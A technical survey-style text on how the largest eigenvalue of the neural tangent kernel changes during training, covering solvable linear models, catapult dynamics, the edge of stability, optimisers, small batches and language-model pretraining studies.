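Karakida and colleagues showed that batch normalisation in the last layer reduces λ_max by subtracting the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation changes λ_max only by a constant factor. How much the subtraction reduces λ_max depends on the number of inputs, n. If n stays fixed while the width m grows, λ_max/n still grows in proportion to m in the usual parametrisation, but with a smaller coefficient. If n grows along with m, their proof shows that λ_max/n grows no faster than √m, and in their experiments it stayed roughly constant.

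Normalising only the hidden layers does not help in a ReLU network, because the activations that enter the last layer are still non-negative and overlap. Layer normalisation, which is common in language models, does not help either. It averages over the units of a layer separately for each input, so it does not remove a shift shared by all the inputs.

These results describe random weights, with averages taken over the whole dataset instead of small batches. They carried over to the start of training in one respect. When Karakida and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,000 inputs, the largest step size that worked shrank as the networks got wider if they used no normalisation, but did not depend on width if they subtracted the mean.

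### How training changes λ_max

Let v be the top eigenvector of Θ, with length one. Differentiating λ_max = vᵀJJᵀv along gradient flow gives

dλ_max/dt = −(2/n) rᵀJ (Σᵢ vᵢ∇²fᵢ) Jᵀv,

provided that λ_max is separate from the next eigenvalue. (The change in v itself drops out, because v has fixed length and already maximises the expression.) So λ_max can change only while there is a residual r, and only if the outputs are curved functions of the parameters. The formula also allows either sign.

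Similarly, *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that the sharpness S rises when −∇L·∇S is positive, meaning that the direction that lowers the loss also raises S. This follows from the chain rule, which doesn't explain why −∇L·∇S is so often positive. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, point out that a leading theory of the edge of stability assumes that it is positive. Explaining the sign requires a model that specifies how the outputs depend on the weights.

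### The smallest solvable model

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, used a linear network with one hidden layer of m units and a single input, equal to 1. Its output is

f = uᵀv/√m,

where u and v are the two lists of weights. They set the target to zero and studied large steps, at which the model behaves quite differently. Here we take gradient flow and any target y.

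The gradient of f with respect to u is v/√m, and the other way round, so Θ is the single number λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m. Gradient flow on (f − y)²/2 moves u at the rate −(f − y)v/√m and v at the rate −(f − y)u/√m. Substituting these into the derivatives of f and λ gives

df/dt = −λ(f − y) and dλ/dt = −4f(f − y)/m.

The first equation is the usual one for the residual. The second shows that λ grows while f lies between zero and the target, and shrinks when f has the wrong sign or has gone past the target. Multiplying the second equation by 2λ and the first by 8f/m produces the same right-hand side, so the quantity

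λ² − 4f²/m

stays constant throughout training.

While f is below y, gradient flow lengthens u + v and shortens u − v by the same factor, so the product of their squared lengths stays constant. This product, divided by m², is the conserved quantity. For m = 1 it is (u² − v²)², the square of the imbalance between the layers. The output is proportional to ‖u + v‖² − ‖u − v‖², and λ to ‖u + v‖² + ‖u − v‖².

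Once the network has fitted its target, f = y, and λ must be

λ_end = √(λ₀² + 4(y² − f₀²)/m),

where λ₀ and f₀ are the starting values.

Take m = 1, u = v = 0.1 and y = 1. Then f starts at 0.01 and λ at 0.02, and the conserved quantity is zero, so λ = 2f at all times. The first equation becomes df/dt = 2f(1 − f), whose solution is the logistic curve

f(t) = 1/(1 + 99e^(−2t)).

The output stays near zero at first, passes 0.1 at about t = 1.2 and one half at about t = 2.3, and then levels off at 1, while λ rises a hundredfold to 2. Had λ stayed at 0.02, the output would have needed until about t = 34 to reach one half. (In this example λ and f rise together because they are proportional, which need not be true of other tasks.)

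If m = 10,000 and again y = 1, with λ = 2 and f = 0 at the start, the formula gives λ_end = √(4 + 0.0004), or about 2.0001. The output reaches one half at about t = 0.35, when λ has hardly changed.

### Starting size, width and targets

When f starts at zero, λ grows by a factor of

√(1 + 4c²), where c = |y|/(λ₀√m).

Chizat and colleagues' laziness criterion, applied to this model, is c, since the residual has size |y|, the second derivative of f has size 1/√m and ‖J‖² is λ₀. The value of c is 0.005 for the wide network and about 50 for the narrow one.

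Small starting weights therefore lead to large relative growth. As λ₀ goes to zero, the final value of λ approaches 2|y|/√m, which does not depend on λ₀. Width matters less than the two examples suggest. If the network with m = 10,000 starts with much smaller weights, so that λ₀ = 0.0002, λ again grows a hundredfold, to 0.02. Large targets also increase the relative growth, although with λ₀ = 2 and m = 10,000 the target would have to be about 173 to double λ.

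Learning can also lower λ. With m = 1 and u = v = 1, the output starts at 1 and λ at 2. If the target is 0.5, λ falls to 1, because the weights have to shrink. If the target is zero, as in the set-up of Lewkowycz and colleagues, then under gradient flow λ can only fall. A rise in λ_max is therefore evidence that the weights had to grow to fit the targets, not a general sign of learning.

### More layers and more inputs

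Depth makes the growth steeper. If a network is a chain of D weights, all equal to w, and its output f is their product, then f = w^D and λ = Dw^(2D−2) = D·f^(2−2/D). With two layers, λ is proportional to the output, while in a very deep chain it is nearly proportional to the output squared. If all weights start at 0.1 and the target is 1, λ grows a hundredfold with two layers and a millionfold with four.

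Yoo and colleagues extended such chains to many inputs by letting the first layer take a vector. For two balanced layers that fit the data exactly, they proved that the sharpness lies between

(σ₁²√Q + d₁²/√Q)/n and (σ₁²√Q + ‖y‖²/√Q)/n.

At an exact fit the sharpness is λ_max/n, so the bounds also apply to λ_max. σ₁ is the largest singular value of the data matrix, and d₁ is the component of the targets along the matching direction. Q, called the dataset difficulty, is the squared length of the shortest weight vector that fits the data in a linear model. For a single input of 1 and a target of 1, both bounds equal 2, as in the solvable model.

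Q increases when the targets depend on directions in which the inputs hardly vary, because a linear model needs large weights to fit such targets. In two-class subsets of CIFAR-10 and two other datasets, Q rose with the number of examples. Yoo and colleagues use this increase to explain Cohen and colleagues' observation that the sharpness of real networks rises further on larger training sets.

Singh and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. For balanced linear networks of depth D that fit whitened inputs X exactly, they proved that

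λ_max/n = D · (‖X‖²/n)^(1/D) · (‖Y‖²/n)^(1−1/D),

where Y holds the targets and the norms are largest singular values. Both fractions stay about the same as n grows, so λ_max/n does not depend on the size of the dataset. The two results are compatible, since whitened inputs vary equally in all directions and Q then stays bounded too. Real images vary very little in most directions, which is where Q can build up.

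The same formula predicts a larger λ_max when one class has far more examples than the others. Singh and colleagues confirmed this for the sharpness of trained networks with whitened inputs, including some with tanh activations, but it did not hold for raw inputs. The formula therefore predicts the effect of depth well but is unreliable for the effect of real data.

The effect of width is also unsettled. Cohen and colleagues found that wider networks sharpen less under cross-entropy, which fits the solvable model, but Yoo and colleagues found no such clear trend for tanh networks under squared loss.

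### Growth without a neural network

The largest eigenvalue may not need layers to grow. In *Second-Order Regression Models Exhibit Progressive Sharpening to the Edge of Stability*, Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022) studied models whose outputs are arbitrary quadratic functions of the parameters. These are the simplest models outside the lazy regime, because J changes as the parameters move but the second derivatives stay fixed.

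With a single output, let ωᵢ be the eigenvalues of its matrix of second derivatives and Jᵢ the components of the gradient along the matching eigenvectors. If the loss is r²/2, gradient flow gives

dr/dt = −λr and d(Jᵢ²)/dt = −2rωᵢJᵢ², with λ = ΣJᵢ².

The residual never changes sign. If the output is too low, r is negative, so the components with positive ωᵢ grow and those with negative ωᵢ shrink. The solvable two-layer model is the special case where the ωᵢ are 1/√m and −1/√m in equal numbers, and the components are those of u + v and u − v. When the positive and negative eigenvalues ωᵢ differ in size, λ can rise even in cases where it could only fall in the symmetric two-layer model.

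If the gradient is split evenly between components that grow and components that shrink at the same relative rate, the two effects cancel at the first instant. But a component that doubles adds more to the sum than one of the same size takes away by halving, so λ soon begins to rise.

Agarwala and colleagues proved a version of this for a model with many outputs, whose residuals, gradients and second derivatives are initially random and independent. In the limit of many outputs and parameters, the expected first derivative of λ_max is zero, and its expected second derivative is the expected λ_max times the variance of the initial residuals, so larger initial errors make λ_max grow faster. Similarly, when the two-layer model starts at f = 0, the first derivative of λ is zero and the second derivative is 4y²λ/m.

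This suggests that an early rise in λ_max needs no special structure in the network or the data. However, the theorem covers only the first moments of training, and in a real network the gradients and second derivatives are not independent. The theorem also does not predict how far λ_max will rise.

### The sizes of the layers

Another explanation is that λ_max rises and falls with the size of the last layer's weights. The network can be written as f = aᵀh, where a holds the output weights and h the activations of the last hidden layer. The part of Θ that comes from the earlier layers contains a twice, so it scales with ‖a‖² if nothing else changes. Experiments in *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* showed that this part is much larger than the part that comes from a itself. In fully connected networks and a ResNet-18, ‖a‖² and λ_max (the paper's definition of sharpness) moved in the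 same direction at most steps, with exceptions around the turning points.

The norm of a is easier to analyse than λ_max. Under gradient flow on the squared loss,

d‖a‖²/dt = −(2/n) rᵀf.

This has the same form as the equation for λ in the solvable model. The output weights grow while the prediction vector points towards the target vector but falls short of it, and shrink whenever the residual is longer than the target vector.

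For a two-layer linear network, *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) approximates λ_max as ‖a‖² times the largest eigenvalue of the data kernel XXᵀ. This assumes that the output layer's contribution to Θ is small. With a single hidden unit and a single input, the approximation gives 1 at the end of training, but the true value is 2.

The output layer is a convenient indicator, but the other layers grow with it. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying any one layer by a positive constant multiplies the output by the same constant, so the sum of the squared weights of every layer changes at the same rate, −(2/n)rᵀf. The differences between the layers' squared norms therefore stay fixed, as u² − v² does in the solvable model. The link between ‖a‖² and λ_max has been observed in training runs, but it isn't a theorem about networks, because rescaling two layers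 can change ‖a‖² arbitrarily.

In linear networks one can bound λ_max by the sizes of all the layers. Singh and colleagues write Θ as a sum with one term per layer, in which each term contains every weight matrix except that layer's own. The largest eigenvalue of a sum is at most the sum of the largest eigenvalues, so

λ_max ≤ ‖X‖² Σₗ ∏ₖ≠ₗ ‖Wₖ‖²,

where ‖Wₖ‖ is again the largest stretching factor of the k-th weight matrix. If the layers are balanced, they all share one value ‖W‖, and λ_max lies between ‖X‖²‖W‖^(2D−2) and D times that. The lower end is close to the truth for real datasets, whose inputs vary mostly in a few directions, and the upper end is close for whitened inputs. In a balanced network of ten layers, a 10% increase in ‖W‖ multiplies both bounds by about 5.6.

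Some methods control these sizes directly. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PC Layer*, proved that gradient descent on certain deep linear networks converges at a geometric rate if the singular values of every layer stay within fixed bounds. They also built a layer that raises the small singular values of a weight matrix relative to the large ones during training. With this layer, a billion-parameter language model trained with AdamW reached the same loss as without it, using half as many tokens. The speed-up is not evidence about λ_max in particular, because the method changes the whole range of singular values.

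### What weight decay does

Weight decay adds a penalty of μ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In the solvable model, the two equations become

df/dt = −λ(f − y) − 2μf and dλ/dt = −4f(f − y)/m − 2μλ.

The quantity λ² − 4f²/m now decays exponentially at the rate 4μ, so λ falls towards 2|f|/√m, the smallest value possible for a given output.

In the narrow network with m = 1 and y = 1, a weight decay penalty of μ = 0.001 makes almost no difference, and λ still rises from 0.02 to 1.998. In the network with m = 10,000 and λ₀ = 2, the output comes close to its target within a few units of time. Weight decay then lowers λ to 0.018 over thousands of units, while the output settles at 0.9. Even a weak penalty can therefore take a wide network out of the lazy regime if training lasts long enough.

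In ReLU networks without biases, the same penalty reduces the growth rate of each layer's squared norm by 2μ times that squared norm. The other term in the growth rate, −(2/n)rᵀf, is the same for every layer. The two terms must cancel in each layer when training converges, so all layers end up with the same squared norm. This removes the part of λ_max that comes only from unequal scaling of the layers, as in the network with u = 10 and v = 0.1, where λ_max is 100.01.

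The exception is the weights just before a batch-normalisation layer. Kim and colleagues found in their measurements that shrinking these weights raises the trace of Θ.

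## How does the step size limit the largest eigenvalue?

Under full-batch gradient descent with squared loss and step size η, λ_max/n cannot remain well above 2/η near a good fit. If it starts above this limit, a short burst of instability can bring it down. If it reaches the limit during training, it usually stops rising and fluctuates there. Gradient flow has no such limit, because infinitely small steps are always stable.

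### Starting above the limit

Lewkowycz and colleagues found the burst in the two-layer linear model f = uᵀv/√m, with one input equal to 1 and a target of zero. A step of gradient descent replaces u by u − ηfv/√m and v by v − ηfu/√m. Multiplying out gives exact updates for the output and for λ, the model's only eigenvalue:

f ← (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m)f

λ ← λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

In a wide network the terms containing f²/m are negligible at first, so λ barely changes and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηλ. Training converges if η is below 2/λ. Above 2/λ the output grows, and after roughly log m steps f² is comparable to m and λ starts to change. If η is below 4/λ, the factor ηλ − 4 is negative, and λ falls until ηλ is less than 2 and the output can keep shrinking. If η is above 4/λ, λ grows along with the output and training diverges.

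Take m = 100, λ = 2 and f = 1. The two thresholds are then η = 1 and η = 2, and a step size of 1.5 lies between them:

| Step | f | λ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −1.98 | 1.99 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 1.93 | 6.98 |
| 3 | −5.88 | 1.69 | 17.28 |
| 4 | 4.47 | 0.93 | 9.99 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The loss rises about 35-fold in three steps and then collapses, while λ ends up near 0.15, far below the limit of 2/1.5, or 1.33. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult mechanism, because training leaves the region where it started and lands in a flatter one. (The output already shrinks between steps 3 and 4, when λ is still 1.69. By then η²f²/m has reached 0.78 and offsets part of ηλ. That help disappears as f shrinks, so lasting convergence still needs λ below 1.33.)

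The conserved quantity from gradient flow shows where the drop in λ comes from. One finite step multiplies u + v by 1 − ηf/√m and u − v by 1 + ηf/√m, so it multiplies λ² − 4f²/m by

(1 − η²f²/m)².

This factor is essentially 1 for tiny steps, but it is 0.05 between steps 3 and 4 of the example. The quantity λ² − 4f²/m is zero only when the two layers' weights, u and v, are equal or opposite, so the catapult removes the parts of them that do not line up.

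The drop in λ does not vanish as the width m grows, provided training lasts about log m steps. This is compatible with the frozen kernel of Jacot and colleagues, whose theorem covers gradient flow over a fixed time. In *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) compare the change at η = 2/λ to a phase transition. As η approaches this threshold from either side, the time needed to reach a given small loss grows as 1/|η − 2/λ|.

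### Catapults in real networks

The model has no nonlinearity, so its thresholds might not have applied to ordinary networks. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested them on networks trained with squared loss and stochastic gradient descent, measuring λ_max/n directly. These included a ReLU network with three hidden layers on MNIST and a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with skip connections, on CIFAR-10. The lower threshold, 2n/λ_max at the start of training, was 6.25 for the MNIST network and 0.18 for the Wide ResNet.

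For step sizes below this threshold, λ_max hardly changed early in training. For step sizes between 2n/λ_max and 4n/λ_max, λ_max/n fell below 2/η, although in the Wide ResNet it rose first. The loss spiked for fewer than ten steps.

The upper threshold was too low for ReLU networks, which could train with step sizes up to about 12n/λ_max, three times the model's limit. Lewkowycz and colleagues could only suggest that ReLU provides another way to reduce curvature. Large step sizes in this range often gave the best test accuracy. *MLPs at the EOC* (Terjék, 2025) proposes a step-size schedule that keeps a network in the catapult phase until training stops.

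Lewkowycz and colleagues also replaced a ReLU network with its linear approximation after ten steps of training. The approximation reached the same accuracy as the full network for step sizes up to about 4n/λ_max. An approximation taken before the first step did not work in this range. So the kernel can change a great deal in a few steps and then stabilise.

### Reaching the limit from below

A network that starts below the limit can still reach it, because training tends to raise the sharpness. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), this rise, called progressive sharpening, occurs only if the sharpness stabilises above its starting value.

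Cohen and colleagues trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using η = 0.01, for which the limit on the sharpness is 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the top eigenvector of the Hessian, and the swings grew from step to step, as they would on a quadratic loss. At first the swings were too small to affect the loss much, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked.

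The loss came back down and continued to fall over long stretches, though not at every step, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200. Cohen and colleagues named this stage the edge of stability. On a quadratic loss, the swings would have kept growing.

They also cut the step size from η = 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. Before the cut, the network was at the edge, with a sharpness of about 200. After it, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only near 300. The larger step size had therefore caused the plateau at 200, and the network could still sharpen further.

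Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, changes the limit to (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak's version and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov's. At β = 0.9 these are 3.8/η and about 1.36/η. The sharpness levelled off at the predicted value in both cases.

All these measurements are of the sharpness, which is close to λ_max/n for squared loss near a good fit. Cohen and colleagues point out that Kopitkov and Indelman had already, in 2020, observed the largest NTK eigenvalue itself level off at 2/η. Very small steps can avoid the edge, but training then takes more of them. With cross-entropy, one network needed 3,700 steps at a step size that was stable throughout and 1,000 at a larger one.

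### Self-stabilisation

Why don't the swings keep growing? Damian, Nichani and Lee found the answer in the third derivatives of the loss, which a quadratic approximation leaves out. Write S for the sharpness and q for the top eigenvector of the Hessian, with length one. If a swing has displaced the parameters by x along q, the gradient there is approximately

∇L + xSq + ½x²∇S.

The middle term is the usual pull back towards the valley floor. It changes sign whenever x does, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides of the valley. Gradient descent moves against this term, so it moves towards lower sharpness.

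Without swings, the sharpness would rise at some rate α = −∇L·∇S. With them it changes at the rate

α − ½x²‖∇S‖²,

which is zero when x² = 2α/‖∇S‖². Smaller swings let the sharpness rise past 2/η, which makes them grow. Larger swings push the sharpness down until it is below 2/η and they die away. The result is a repeating cycle in which the sharpness overshoots the limit, falls below it and starts to rise again. As Terjék notes, Damian and colleagues proved their result in a simplified setting. The catapult works in much the same way, except that it starts with λ_max already above the limit and usually happens once.

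The later theory of central flows describes the average path and leaves out the individual swings. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) set it out in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* as

dw/dt = −η[∇L + ∇⟨Σ, H⟩],

where H is the Hessian, Σ is a matrix obtained by solving a convex optimisation problem at each moment, and the brackets multiply the two matrices entry by entry and add up the results. The second term penalises sharpness. If only one direction is unstable, we can take this term to be ½x²∇S with x² at its balancing value. The sum in the square brackets is then ∇L with its component along ∇S removed, so on average the network follows the loss downhill as far as it can without getting sharper.

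In fully connected, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks, the central flow roughly matched the time-averaged path of gradient descent. The central flow requires a smooth loss, so Jiang and colleagues replaced VGG-11's ReLU activations and max-pooling with smooth alternatives for these runs.

### Cross-entropy and Adam

Under cross-entropy the limit still applies to the sharpness, but it no longer translates into a fixed limit on λ_max. If a two-class network assigns probability p to the correct class on every example, the extra factor p(1 − p) in the Gauss–Newton matrix changes the limit to

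λ_max/n < 2/(ηp(1 − p)).

This limit is 8/η at p = 0.5 and about 202/η at p = 0.99. The step size therefore restrains λ_max early in training but hardly at all once the classifier is confident, which is why λ_max/n could keep rising in Cohen and colleagues' classifiers while the sharpness dropped. Before that drop, the sharpness hovered slightly further above 2/η in their cross-entropy runs than in their squared-loss runs.

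The optimiser Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the typical size of that parameter's gradient. If P is the diagonal matrix of these estimates, the relevant curvature is the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), the preconditioned sharpness. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive its limit as

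(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁),

where γ is the strength of weight decay and β₁ is Adam's momentum parameter. With β₁ = 0.9 and no weight decay, the limit is 38/η.

Near a good fit under squared loss, the same algebra that links JᵀJ to Θ shows that the preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of JP⁻¹Jᵀ/n, so the limit applies to this preconditioned kernel. If every entry of P grows fourfold, λ_max can also grow fourfold without bringing training any closer to instability. For a network trained with Adam, the step size alone is therefore not enough to predict the value at which λ_max will stop growing.

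### Small batches

Most training uses small random batches instead of the full dataset. Cohen and colleagues noted that the sharpness then does not settle at any fixed value. Larger steps and smaller batches still keep it lower.

Agarwala and Pennington (2024), in *High dimensional analysis reveals conservative sharpening and a stochastic edge of stability*, showed that small batches have a separate stability limit. For squared loss and a fixed kernel, the average residual obeys the full-batch rule and shrinks if ηλ_max/n is below 2. But its squared size can still grow, because each batch updates the network using only some of the examples. When all the eigenvalues are well below the full-batch limit, the squared size stays under control roughly if

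η·trace(Θ)/(2Bn) < 1,

where B is the batch size.

The simplest case is Θ = aI, in which fitting one example has no effect on the others. A step on a batch multiplies the residual of each example in it by 1 − ηa/B, so training is stable if η is below 2B/a, which is exactly the limit given by the trace formula. The full-batch limit is 2n/a. With a thousand examples and batches of one, the largest stable step is a thousand times smaller than with the full batch. In general, the trace limit equals the full-batch limit multiplied by B and divided by the effective rank, so the trace limit is tighter roughly when the effective rank exceeds the batch size.

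A more accurate version of the condition is

(η/B) Σᵢ (λᵢ/n)/(2 − ηλᵢ/n) < 1.

This sum approximates a quantity that Agarwala and Pennington call the noise kernel norm. Eigenvalues close to the full-batch limit contribute much more to the sum because their denominators are small, but many moderate eigenvalues can together still push the sum past its own limit.

Small batches also slow the growth of λ_max, an effect that Agarwala and Pennington call conservative sharpening. In a random quadratic model like that of Agarwala and colleagues, batch noise raises the eigenvalues in the first step but then slows their growth. The slowdown increases at least with the cube of the corresponding singular value of J, so it affects λ_max most. This could explain why the trace reaches its limit in small-batch training while λ_max stays below 2n/η.

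Their experiments support this account. On 2,500 MNIST images with squared loss, λ_max/n ended close to 2/η over a wide range of step sizes when the batches were large. With small batches it stayed below that value, and its final size depended mainly on η/B. At intermediate step sizes and a batch size of one, the noise kernel norm rose above 1, then fell below it and stayed there. This rise and fall happened only once, over a long timescale, unlike the rapid swings at the full-batch edge of stability.

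The best distance from the edge also differs from the full-batch case. The lowest training losses on MNIST came from runs in which the noise kernel norm ended between 0.6 and 0.8. Closer to 1, noise slows the fit along every eigenvector, whereas at the full-batch edge only one direction is affected. Agarwala and Pennington could not calculate the norm exactly for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, so they estimated it from the trace, with a correction for momentum. The estimate remained of order one as they varied the step size a hundredfold, and the lowest test errors came with median values between 0.4 and 0.8.

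### The kernel turns towards the targets

The edge of stability also changes the eigenvectors of Θ. Jiang, Cohen and Li studied this with the kernel-target alignment, yᵀΘy/(‖y‖²‖Θ‖_F), where ‖Θ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Multiplying Θ by a constant doesn't change the alignment, so the alignment can rise while λ_max falls. In the two-input example with targets 3 and 1, the alignment is 74/(10 × 9.06), or 0.82. If both targets were 2, they would lie along the top eigenvector and the alignment would be 0.99.

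The experiments used full-batch gradient descent with squared loss. For each task, Jiang and colleagues trained from the same starting weights with several step sizes, in most cases until the runs reached about the same training loss. The tasks were:

- a two-layer linear network on 200 random inputs with 400 coordinates each, three of the inputs drawn at a larger scale than the others;
- a four-layer fully connected network, a small vision transformer, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, each on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, with targets of 1 and −1;
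- BERT-small, a language model, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews using 1,024 examples;
- VGG-11 on 2,000 images from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, compared after equal amounts of training time, meaning steps multiplied by step size.

In every task, larger step sizes led to a larger share of the target vector lying along the leading eigenvectors of Θ. Overall alignment was also higher in the two-class tasks and the linear network. The same happened in the fully connected network with batches of 1,024 and 256, although those runs had no clear cycles of rising and falling sharpness.

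In the full-batch runs, the alignment rose mainly while the sharpness was falling. The table gives the average change in alignment per step in each successive period:

| Network | While sharpness fell | While it rose |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.0029, 0.0048, 0.0065 | 0.0003, −0.0014 |
| Vision transformer | 0.00067, 0.00033, 0.00023 | −0.00004, −0.00005, −0.00004 |
| VGG-11 | 0.0336, 0.0043 | 0.0006 |

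The periods of falling sharpness were much shorter. In the vision transformer, the alignment rose by 0.0100 during the first, which lasted 15 steps, then fell by 0.0034 over the next 90 steps, when sharpness was rising. The periods in the table cover only short stretches of training, from 36 steps for VGG-11 to about 300 for the transformer.

Something else could have driven both changes in this correlation. The central flow allows a more direct test, because it differs from gradient flow only in its sharpness penalty. Jiang and colleagues switched the penalty off from each of three points along a central flow for the fully connected network, and the alignment was lower than with the penalty on. They found the same in other architectures, which is good evidence that holding the sharpness down raises the alignment in these networks.

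### Why lower sharpness goes with higher alignment

Jiang and colleagues explain the effect in a two-layer linear network. They assume that early in training the hidden activations, as a units-by-inputs matrix, take the form abᵀ and the output weights the form caᵀ, where a is a fixed vector of length one. The output vector is then cb, and the kernel is

Θ = c²XᵀX + bbᵀ,

where the columns of X are the inputs. The first term reflects the geometry of the data, and the second depends on what the network has learned. By the approximation for two-layer linear networks given earlier, the sharpness is roughly proportional to c².

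Just before and just after a drop in sharpness, the network nearly fits its targets, so cb ≈ y. Then b points along y, and

‖b‖²/c² ≈ ‖y‖²/c⁴.

If the sharpness falls by 10%, c² also falls by 10%, and this ratio rises by about 23%. The learned term becomes larger relative to the data term, and the leading eigenvectors of Θ turn towards y.

During the drop, c² falls while ‖b‖² grows, which would not happen under gradient flow. The error oscillates along the top eigenvector of XᵀX, and each step multiplies the component of b in that direction by roughly 1 − ηS, where S is the approximate sharpness. This factor exceeds one in magnitude while S is above 2/η. The growth of ‖b‖² comes from a term of order η² that earlier analyses usually dropped.

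The theorem assumes that the one-unit structure holds exactly, that XᵀX has a few large eigenvalues and an almost flat tail, and that the weights of the linear target function are spread evenly over the data's principal directions. It also assumes that, during training, only the top eigenvalue comes near the stability limit, the error does not grow too large, and the loss after the drop in sharpness is no higher than before it. For two-layer ReLU networks, Jiang and colleagues defined a similar ratio from the eigenvalues of the two layers' kernels and found that it jumped when the sharpness fell, but they had no proof.

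They also measured yᵀΘ⁻¹y, which appears in a well-known bound on test error. Written in terms of the eigenvectors of Θ, it is

Σᵢ (vᵢᵀy)²/λᵢ,

so it is small when the targets lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Jiang and colleagues divided it by ‖y‖²‖Θ⁻¹‖_F to remove the effect of scale. In the two-input example, this normalised value is 0.29 for the targets 3 and 1 and 0.11 if both targets are 2.

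In the linear network, the normalised value dropped suddenly when the sharpness fell, and dropped further with larger step sizes. The fully connected network had many eigenvalues too small to invert reliably, so Jiang and colleagues first added 0.0005λ_max to every eigenvalue. With this adjustment, the value fell throughout the period they examined, and faster while the sharpness was falling. Because the value is normalised, these drops show that the kernel's directions improved, but not how much the bound itself changed.

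### Language models in 2026

Language models are trained with cross-entropy, batches that are small relative to the data, and optimisers such as Adam, so none of the simple limits on λ_max applies to them directly. Computing the sharpness of a large model also takes a lot of compute. Kalra and colleagues therefore measured the smallest step size, η_c, at which a model's next update raises the loss, and called 2/η_c the critical sharpness. Measuring it takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. For gradient descent on a locally quadratic loss, the critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it can't exceed the largest of them, which is the sharpness.

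In GPT-style models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, the preconditioned sharpness fell as the step size increased during warmup, stayed at the predicted limit while the step size was constant, and rose as the step size decayed. The critical sharpness changed similarly, but was somewhat below the limit while the step size was constant. Kalra and colleagues also found progressive sharpening in saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

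In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model was at the edge of stability without assuming a formula for the limit. They took a quadratic approximation of the loss at a checkpoint and added a small penalty to cancel any downward curvature, which would make the optimiser diverge at any step size. They then ran the optimiser on this approximation, using the same sequence of batches and several step sizes. If the run stayed bounded at the real step size but diverged at a slightly larger one, the model was at the edge.

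The experiments covered more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. Many checkpoints were at the edge, but far from all. After the early phase of training, the approximation remained bounded at every step size tested if the batch size was below a certain value. Models also left the edge when the step size dropped, and after a large enough drop they did not return. With a very large peak step size of 0.04, the estimated limit averaged only about a tenth of the step size in use. Training did not diverge, but the final loss was worse.

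Muon, a newer optimiser, needs yet another measure. It replaces the gradient of each weight matrix by a matrix with the same singular vectors but with every non-zero singular value set to one, so the size of the update does not shrink with the gradient. To second order, an update D with step size η changes the loss by

−ηg + ½η²⟨D, H[D]⟩,

where g is the sum of the gradient's singular values and ⟨D, H[D]⟩ is the curvature along D. The two terms cancel when the curvature divided by g equals 2/η. A model can therefore reach the limit because its gradient gets smaller, even if its curvature does not change.

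Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied Muon without momentum in models of 22 million to 1 billion parameters. In the runs they measured, the largest such ratio over all allowed directions still levelled off near 2/η, but the other signs of the edge no longer coincided with this. In the 130-million-parameter models, the expected change in loss per step reached zero before the ratio reached its limit, and successive updates were far from cancelling each other.

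These three studies measured the curvature of the loss along various directions. Under cross-entropy, λ_max can rise while that curvature stays at its limit, so we cannot infer from their results how large λ_max became in the language models.

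## When and by how much does it grow in real networks?

In most networks tracked during training, the NTK changes fastest in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), and its trace is larger at the end of training than at the start. Far fewer studies have tracked λ_max. Most report the trace, the kernel's direction as a matrix, or how well the kernel predicts, and any of these can change while λ_max stays the same.

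### Computing λ_max without storing the kernel

Θ is usually too large to store. It has 500,000 rows for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and ten classes, and *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2023) puts its size at more than 1.8 terabytes. But finding λ_max requires only products of Θ with vectors, and Θv = J(Jᵀv) can be computed in two steps without forming J. First, backpropagation computes Jᵀv, the gradient of the weighted sum of outputs vᵀf. The second step multiplies the result, u, by J. This Jacobian-vector product is the rate at which the outputs change as the parameters move along u, and standard software computes it in one forward pass. Both steps can process the data in batches.

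Power iteration computes this product repeatedly, starting from a random vector v of length one and rescaling the result to length one each time. Each multiplication scales the component along vᵢ by λᵢ, so the component along the top eigenvector grows relative to the others and vᵀΘv approaches λ_max from below. In the two-input example, starting from (1, 0), the estimates are 5, 8.90 and 8.999.

This works faster when the gap between the first two eigenvalues is larger. For the MNIST kernel of Jacot and colleagues, each round shrinks the unwanted components at least 42-fold relative to the top one. A network with several outputs may have several top eigenvalues of similar size, in which case v settles slowly. The estimate of λ_max becomes accurate much sooner, because any mixture of those eigenvectors gives nearly the same value.

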